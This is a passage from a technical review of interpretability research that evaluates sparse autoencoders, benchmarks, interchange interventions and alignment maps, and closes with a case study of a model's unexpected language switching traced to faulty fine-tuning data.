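| Random baselines | Scores that a system can get without learning | Whether an advantage over the baseline comes from real features | A partly random SAE scored 0.69 in probing with one latent, and a fully trained one 0.72 |
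| Known ground truth | The assumption that good reconstruction means correct features | Whether real networks resemble the artificial data | Three SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features |
| Paraphrase | A code that depends on exact wording | False claims, and codes based on meaning | Rewording NLA texts barely lowered the FVE, whereas faint noise ruined CycleGAN's photographs |
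| Intervention on the original | Accounts that predict the wrong effect | Steps and states that nobody thought to change | Zeroing the XOR network's middle values stops it from answering "true", but its CLT predicts no change |
| Further training | The assumption that equal outputs mean equal knowledge | How the networks differ inside | A student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly |
| Prediction on unfamiliar inputs | Labels that fit only familiar data | Inputs that nobody tried | The "living room" latent didn't respond to French |

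An intermediate can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, nearly all of the most important latents recurred across runs. But the same penalty favours absorption, so every run might learn a "starts with S" latent with the same exceptions. Repeated training would not reveal those exceptions, but checking the latent against a list of words and their first letters would.

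Researchers have such an answer key only for artificial data and for claims about the input itself. For claims about how a real model processes its input, they have to rely mainly on interventions and predictions, which they can compare with what the model does.

### Whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks

If an SAE's latents match the features a model uses, they should make some practical tasks easier. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared these probes with logistic regression (a linear probe) and four other standard methods, all applied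 directly to the activations.

Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task and only then tested it on unseen data. When SAE probes were among the options, they were picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs.

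One apparent success depended on a weak comparison. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token in 19.6 per cent of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

These results are stronger evidence against SAEs as classifiers than against the latents themselves. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe can learn a useful direction without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

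SAEs have also done poorly at steering a model's output towards a concept. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared SAE latents with simple alternatives. According to Chanin's summary, SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than a direction computed by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Chanin also cites a 2025 progress update in which Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind report similar problems on a safety-relevant classification task. According to its title, the team was giving SAE research a lower priority.

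Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and steering with them worked almost as well as LoRA, the benchmark's reference method. The dictionaries therefore contained useful directions, and part of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong ones. But supervision requires labelled data, which is also enough to compute the difference between two averages.

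### Known and unknown concepts

Another reply is that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) attributes the negative results to tasks in which researchers already know the concept they want to detect or strengthen. It argues that SAEs are more promising for finding unknown concepts, such as an unexpected property that biases a model or predicts a health outcome.

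Two findings by Kantamneni and colleagues fit this distinction. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but its activations conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where they conflicted were in fact ungrammatical, and three language models, by majority vote, judged 25 per cent of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

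The other latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's well, although it responded mainly to punctuation. This worked because of a flaw in the data, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space.

The researchers first found both problems through the SAE, whose ready-made list of labelled latents made them easier to notice. Logistic regression could also reveal them once the researchers examined which texts it responded to. The SAE was useful here whether or not its latents were the model's own features, because the researchers could confirm each problem in the data. Discovery is therefore a less demanding use of an SAE than explaining a model, as long as someone can check the result without the SAE.

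### Interpretability scores and steering

A latent with a clear label isn't necessarily a good one to steer with. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and measured how well short descriptions predicted when the latents were active. They then steered the models with the latents. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The steering score was the harmonic mean

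3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. An output that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore gets no credit.

The two scores had a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.30, which is the share of SAE pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the scores agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated scores. The correlation was stronger among SAEs with about 50 active latents (0.54), but there was no clear correlation among those with several hundred.

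Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but the scores were no longer associated with interpretability. One likely reason is that the description of when a latent is active depends on its encoder, while steering uses only its decoder direction. Absorption is one way the description can fail to match the effect of that direction.

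### What benchmarks can distinguish

For years, researchers compared SAE designs mainly by the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, meaning how accurately an SAE reconstructs at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether a better trade-off brings other improvements. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure of fidelity was the loss recovered,

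(H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_original),

where H is the language model's next-token loss when its activations are set to zero, replaced by the SAE's reconstruction or left alone. If these losses are 10, 2.4 and 2, the SAE recovers 7.6/8, or 95 per cent.

A better trade-off did not reliably improve the other measures. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed more accurately. Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and generally scored higher on interpretability, but absorption got worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could use a separate one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing from its code about what the activations have in common.

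Noise could explain part of this disagreement, since two measures of the same quality will also disagree if one is unreliable. Chanin's audit tested several of the measures on the artificial activations from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose true features are known. The audit included a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true features and their exact strengths, which any good measure should rank first.

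The spurious correlation removal measure failed this check. To compute it, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. They then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. With the usual 10 deletions, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, SAEs whose directions were closer to the true features tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

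Sparse probing did much better, with correlations as high as 0.87. But on tasks about a single feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probe could therefore no longer distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, three times each. On several measures, a different version scored best in each run. Only seven of 34 measures separated the versions clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. Two of the other three used probing with the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the usual five. Researchers can thus measure reconstruction precisely, but most of their measures of the qualities they care about are too noisy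 to detect small differences.

This weakens the evidence from SAEBench but does not overturn its conclusion. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two measures Chanin recommends against, are among the five that favoured Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is a stronger example, because Bussmann and colleagues found a tenfold difference in absorption between two designs with nearly the same explained variance. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

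### Several explanations can fit one network

Interventions seem to avoid these problems because researchers observe the original network's own response. But several conflicting accounts may predict that response correctly. Consider a network that computes XOR, with inputs a and b equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two neurons,

p = ReLU(a + b)
q = ReLU(a + b − 1),

and answers "true" if p − 2q is greater than 0.5.

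| Inputs | p | q | p − 2q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| One true | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 0 | False |

Two accounts of the network fit every input. In the first, p records whether at least one input is true, q records whether both are, and the network answers "true" when p's condition holds and q's does not. In the second, p already contains the answer, because the answer is "true" exactly when p is 1.

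An interchange intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we run the network with both inputs false, but copy in the value of p from a run with both inputs true. Then p is 2 and q is 0, so the network answers "true". The "at least one but not both" account predicts this, since the copied value means "at least one" and q still means "not both". The account that p contains the answer wrongly predicts "false", since that is what the copied value would mean. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which an account correctly predicts the network's answer.

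Suppose the network has two more neurons, r = ReLU(a − b) and s = ReLU(b − a), and answers "true" if p − 2q + r + s is greater than 0.5. Each pair of neurons still computes XOR when the other is disabled. The first pair, p and q, computes it as "at least one but not both", while r and s compute it as "one without the other". A search for a small part of the network that reproduces all its answers could therefore find either pair and miss the other.

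Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. Their networks learned simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Many different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation either. In a network trained on XOR, both algorithms they tried had perfect IIA, and each matched several different sets of neurons.

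Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for accounts that conflicted, either because the intermediate steps differed or because the same steps were assigned to different neurons. The accounts were therefore not compatible descriptions at different levels of detail.

They discuss several responses. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to understand it could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several complementary tests. In the four-neuron example, disabling p and q together leaves every answer unchanged, which would show anyone who thought the network relied only on those two neurons that their account was incomplete. A larger network has far more combinations of neurons than anyone can test, so some ambiguity may remain in practice.

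### When the map does the computing

In language models, researchers train an alignment map because they don't expect each step of an algorithm to have its own neuron. The map is invertible and converts a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which the researchers assign to a step in the algorithm. To test the alignment, they swap those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish. Training adjusts the map so that the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

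Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, this procedure can align a network with almost any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can,
- every layer's activation still distinguishes every input,
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer,
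- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps,
- the network performs the task correctly.

The theorem holds because the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. If an activation identifies the input it came from, the map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate values for that input and put them in the assigned coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to whatever activation makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The same freedom made zero reconstruction error compatible with any invertible re-coding, and here it produces a perfect score on a causal test.

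In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found good alignments even for networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to" with the right name. The algorithm had a single intermediate value, the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100 per cent for untrained Pythia models with random weights.

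The choice of map also changed the conclusions about a small network trained to determine whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed easy to find in the early layers but much harder in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

### Restricting the map

If unrestricted maps make the test trivial, researchers have to restrict them, usually to linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation. For the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect from the start of training. This pattern favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. The IIA of linear maps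 sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Using linear maps also assumes that the relevant features are directions, which is doubtful for some of them.

Another option is to report how complex a map has to be to align the model with the algorithm. For the Pythia model, simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests that the model itself was doing more of the computation. But there is no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

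Testing on new inputs is a more direct check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. The map had fitted the training names rather than a general representation of their order. They prove only that a suitable map exists, not that training on limited data will find one that works on other inputs.

These findings undermine some causal tests more than others. In the Dallas experiment, researchers had trained the latents to reproduce MLP outputs, not to make a swap between Texas and California succeed, so the experiment could easily have failed. The causal editing score for SAEs is more vulnerable because it includes a mask trained to make the edits work. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with nearly random directions can score as well on it as fully trained ones. A causal test provides stronger evidence when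 researchers settle on the interpretation beforehand and tune little to the test itself.

### The language-switching investigation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence to investigate early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian.

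The NLA's texts mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", the word that might seem to explain the reply. An activation in a model like this depends only on the current token and those before it, so neither "vodka" nor the reply could have caused these mentions. The texts suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker writing in a second language. This gave the researchers a hypothesis they might not have considered otherwise, but it was weak evidence because NLA texts contain many false claims. The verbalizer might also have guessed "Russian" itself from signs of slightly unusual English in the activation.

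Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This test used only the original model, not the NLA. It showed, as the early mentions of Russian had suggested, that the switch did not require the word "vodka". It did not show that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, since some other part of the prompt could have triggered the reply without that representation.

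To test whether the pattern held beyond one conversation, they counted mentions of languages in the NLA's texts for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language the model later used appeared in the texts well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made it unlikely that the NLA named foreign languages at random and happened to be right about Russian. But all five transcripts contained a switch, so the count doesn't show how often the texts name a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

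The mentions were persistent and often came before anything in the prompt that could justify them, so the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to look for traces of another language in English text and to answer in that language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

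The data provided evidence that anyone with access could check without an NLA, and suggested a plausible origin for the behaviour in all five languages. They did not prove that the faulty examples caused it. Researchers could test this by retraining the model without those examples and checking whether the switching stops. If it stopped, that would support the explanation they found with the NLA's help, but many of the individual claims in the NLA's texts could still be false.
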